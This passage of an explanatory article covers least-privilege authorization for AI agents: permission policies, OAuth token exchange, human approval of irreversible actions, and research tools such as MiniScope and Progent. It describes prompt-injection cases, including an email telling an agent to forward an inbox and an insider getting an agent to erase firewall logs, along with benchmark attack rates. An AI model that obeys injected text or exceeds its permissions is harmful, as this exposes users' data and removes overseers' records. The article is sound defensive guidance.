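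The NCSC also helped write guidance with agencies from four other countries, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May. It recommends keeping a register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges.

The shop's agent should have separate identities for staging and production, so that a mistake in testing can't affect live orders. Some platforms can enforce part of this separation. Abdelwahab explains that administrators on Railway can mark an environment as restricted, which stops ordinary members from viewing its variables and logs but still lets them trigger deployments.

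Neither the NCSC nor NIST has finished its work on agents. The NCSC's August advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it. NIST's project began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still asks for feedback on what the project should cover. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) Meanwhile, NIST recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE.

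### The support agent's new policy

The developers start with the agent's tasks: answering questions about orders, drafting refunds and saving attachments. For each task they write down the records and actions it needs, which gives a policy like this:

```
Identity: support-agent-production

Allow  read  current and archived orders    this customer's only
Allow  add   draft refunds                  this customer's only
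Allow  add   files in support-attachments   no replacing or deleting
Allow  send  text to the support model      up to $100 a day
Deny   everything else
```

The policy names one storage folder instead of using a wildcard, which would automatically cover folders created later. If the shop creates a payroll folder next year, the agent won't have access to it unless somebody adds it to the policy.

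The query tool, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, now uses two database logins. One can only read orders, and the other can only add draft refunds. If someone finds a flaw in the lookup function, they still can't use it to change an order.

The tool should accept an order number or a range of dates, not a database query written by the model. Ordinary code also has to supply the customer's identity, because the model could choose the wrong customer.

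| Action | Old access | New access |
|---|---|---|
| Look up this customer's orders, including last year's | Yes | Yes |
| Save a draft refund for this customer | Yes | Yes |
| Read every customer's address | Yes | No |
| Delete orders | Yes | No |
| Issue refunds | Yes | No |
| Delete other files in the project | Yes | No |
| Create virtual machines or act as other service accounts | Yes | No |

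When a customer reports a duplicate order, the agent can now only pass the report to an employee.

Backups need a separate account, preferably in a separate cloud project. The backup program should be able to add copies but not delete old ones, and the agent should not be able to read the program's credentials. An attacker who took over the agent, or even the live project's administrator account, would then have no direct way to erase the copies.

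Logs need similar protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to most of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

### Permissions for one task

The shop's policy lets the agent draft a refund even when a customer only wants to know where a parcel is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five levels at which a developer can limit access:

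- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- which values the agent may pass to it, such as a recipient or an amount
- how much of the result goes back to the model
- how much authority a sub-agent receives when the agent hands it part of the work

Developers can't assume that their agent framework handles all of these. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they limited which tools were available but didn't check by default whether each call was authorised.

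Cloud platforms offer one way to narrow access for a single task. When a program takes on a role at AWS, it can attach a session policy, which is an extra set of limits for that login:

permissions in the session = permissions in the role ∩ permissions in the session policy

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. Suppose the role allows reading orders and adding draft refunds. A session policy that allows reading and deleting orders would leave the agent able only to read them, because the role doesn't allow deletion and the session policy doesn't allow draft refunds. A mistake in the session policy can therefore leave the agent with more of the role's access than it should have, but it can't give the agent access that the role lacks.

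The program should set these limits before the agent reads any outside text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that works this way. A model predicts from the task which permissions the agent will need, and ordinary code sets those permissions as the maximum before the agent sees the repository's files or any tool output. Because the maximum is already set, an instruction hidden in the repository can't raise it. Sub-agents get their permissions from within the same maximum.

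More simply, the shop's website can ask customers to choose between "Where is my parcel?" and "I want a refund". Ordinary code can then start a read-only session for the first choice and allow draft refunds only for the second.

### Acting for a particular customer

An agent can also act with the authority of the person it serves. It usually does this through OAuth, a standard that lets a program get limited access to someone's account without learning the password. An extension called token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another suited to the next step.

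Suppose Ana logs in to the shop's website and asks the agent about a late parcel:

1. The shop's login server issues a token for Ana. The website's server keeps it and doesn't pass it to the agent.
2. The agent program sends the website's server its own token, which identifies it as the support agent.
3. The website's server sends both tokens to the login server and asks for a new one that can read orders through the query tool. In the language of the standard, Ana's token is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token.
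4. The login server checks both tokens and its own rules about which agents may act for customers. It issues a token that names Ana as the customer and the agent as the actor, and that expires after five minutes.
5. The website's server passes the new token to the agent program, which includes it in its request to the query tool.
6. The query tool checks the token, looks up Ana's orders with its own database login, and records that the agent acted for Ana.

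| Token | What it allows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's login token | Anything Ana can do on the website, such as placing orders | The website's server |
| The agent's own token | Identifying the agent, but not reading any customer's records | The agent program |
| The exchanged token | Reading Ana's orders for five minutes | The agent program, which shows it to the query tool |
| The database password | Reading all orders | The query tool |

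The model doesn't need any of the four. If Ben, another customer, asks for Ana's orders, the query tool returns only Ben's, because the agent's token for that conversation identifies Ben. The shop can therefore use customers' shop accounts instead of cloud permissions to follow AWS's advice on matching an agent's privileges to those of its users.

The protection depends on how the shop sets up its login server. RFC 8693 defines how to request an exchange, but the server's own rules determine how much access the new token grants. A badly configured server could return a token with as much access as Ana's. If the exchange leaves out the agent's identity, the new token can look like Ana's own, and the query tool's log would not show that an agent was involved.

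A user's permissions should only be an upper limit on what an agent can do. In the Kiro outage, the agent had its operator's permissions, which were already too broad. NIST warns that agents running under a person's local account can impersonate that person and get similarly broad access. An agent working for an administrator therefore needs its own policy, and should be able to do only what both that policy and the administrator's permissions allow.

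An OAuth scope can also be too coarse for the task. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer OAuth extension, can include such details, and NIST cites it as a way to make permissions more precise. *Beyond OAuth* objects that each call would still need its own permission, so users would have to confirm every step. It proposes deriving the permitted operations from the user's whole request instead. But requests are often ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could produce broader permissions than the user intended.

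### Controls on irreversible actions

The shop still has to delete duplicate orders. The safest arrangement is a small deletion service that holds the only database login able to delete orders. The agent can send the service an order number and a reason. An employee approves the request on a page the agent can't operate, and the service deletes that order. The approval has to apply to a specific order number, or the agent could get approval for one order and delete another.

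The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends human approval for actions where errors could cause serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that mistakes a harmful deletion for a harmless one would probably also fail to ask for approval.

The deletion service can also hide an order at first and erase it two days later, much like Railway's 48-hour delay, so that the shop can restore the order in the meantime. Nobody can take back an email containing someone's address once it has been sent. For emails and payments, the delay therefore has to come before the action, for example by holding each refund for an hour so that somebody can cancel it.

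### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which someone with a stolen password sends the owner repeated confirmation requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. Constant requests from an agent can lead its user to click "allow" in the same way, even without an attacker.

Agents differ in when they ask users for permission. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude asked before every call to a user's own MCP servers, while Codex ran low-risk actions automatically and asked about high-risk ones such as network access. When a user connected an outside account such as Gmail, ChatGPT and Claude asked once and then used the granted permissions without asking again.

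It makes sense for the shop to save employees' attention for requests that need judgement. Ordinary code could approve refunds under $10, up to a daily total, when the delivery company has marked the parcel as lost. With fewer requests to check, employees would have more time to notice an odd one.

The NCSC advises first deciding how much autonomy the agent needs. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC distinguishes agents that only suggest actions, agents that act with approval for each step, and agents that act alone. The shop can choose a different level for each action. Its agent only suggests refunds but looks up orders by itself.

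### Working out minimal permissions automatically

Researchers have also tried to reduce the work of approving permissions by having software calculate what each task needs. MiniScope does this with OAuth scopes. It first uses each service's documentation to list the operations that each scope allows. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for a set of scopes that covers every operation in the plan, while keeping the sum of the number of operations each scope allows as small as possible.

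Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always allow the account the fewest operations. Suppose a plan has two operations. Scope A covers the first and allows three operations in total, and scope B covers the second and allows four. If A and B have no operations in common, together they allow seven. Scope C covers both planned operations and allows only five. Overlap between scopes is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one scope.

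MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. It keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent a session token that works only for approved operations.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked five language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the minimal set 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. The method also revealed excess access in products already in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions that covered 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, although its advertised read-only features needed only 32.

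Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, since one operation that deletes emails can do more harm than ten that read calendar settings. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines how two sets of permissions can each be sufficient and minimal even though neither contains the other. Somebody then has to decide which set's extra access is less dangerous. MiniScope lets developers change the weight of each scope, but it doesn't provide guidance on what the weights should be.

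Progent, described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, works at a finer level. Its rules apply to the values an agent passes to a tool as well as to the tool itself. A language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary code checks every call against them. In the main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
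2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack. This widens the agent's access, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name. This narrows the agent's access, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules don't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the message also fools the model that writes the rules, its proposal to allow email would be another widening and would need approval.

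Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks logical constraints, to tell whether a proposed rule change widens or narrows the set of allowed calls. It accepts the change automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the current rules forbid.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB):

| | AgentDojo | ASB |
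|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without a defence | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| Successful attacks with Progent | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Completion of the user's own tasks | Maintained | About the same |

These reductions are large, but the runs didn't test the approval step, because the researchers had Progent approve every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. The improvement therefore came from the rules the model wrote. The solver's guarantee only matters if someone can reject a widening. In a separate AgentDojo test, a person reviewed the first rules and every widening, and no attacks succeeded.

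The main tests of Progent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models may resist more attacks on their own, leaving fewer for Progent to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's output could cause Progent to relax its own rules. Requiring the operator to approve every change that loosens the rules addresses this criticism, as long as the operator doesn't approve all such changes automatically. Neither Progent nor MiniScope stops attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as a message that gets an agent to recommend the attacker's product.

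Approval was needed much less often in Progent's tests than in MiniScope's, though the figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of rule changes and the other a share of requests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope's study didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks the agent completed.

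Similar methods can restrict agent skills. *SkillScope* confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 real skills were over-privileged. Its restrictions prevented 88.56% of the excessive actions the researchers had triggered, and the skills could still complete their legitimate tasks.

### When narrow permissions get in the way

Developers have good reasons to give agents broad access. The first is that they often can't know the task in advance. In Progent's example, nobody could have known that the agent needed Slack until it opened Alice's email. Agents completed fewer tasks when Shi and colleagues kept the rules fixed than when Progent could widen the rules.

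The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary. This works when a person is there to approve requests, but an agent that runs overnight has to wait until morning unless someone has approved some additional scopes in advance.

Tight permissions also break useful work by accident, sometimes because scope names are misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Microsoft Outlook's Mail.ReadWrite doesn't include everything in Mail.Read, despite its name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge authorization systems by wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

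Some services don't offer narrow permissions. According to NIST, API keys typically give broad access with no way to restrict it. Services that do have scopes differ widely in how finely they divide access. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Slack had 84 scopes for 247 operations, while Google's storage service had five for 81. Even so, Slack's usual permission to send messages covers everyone in the workspace.

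A company can get around this by putting a small program in front of the service. The program holds the broad key and offers the agent only a few actions, as the shop's upload tool does. But someone has to write and maintain the program, and it has to check whose request it is carrying out, or it becomes another confused deputy.

These objections are strongest for general assistants and coding agents, whose work changes from hour to hour, and much weaker for the shop's agent, which does the same few tasks every day. If the agent's policy is too narrow, a customer has to wait for an employee to help, which is less harmful than risking the loss of thousands of orders again with a policy that is too broad.

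The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out many agents that companies already run, probably including one that reads customers' orders. The Centre's advice to increase access in stages is easier to follow. The shop could start with order lookups, record every request the policy blocks, and have an employee review them each week. If honest customers keep needing something the agent can't do, the developers can add that one permission.
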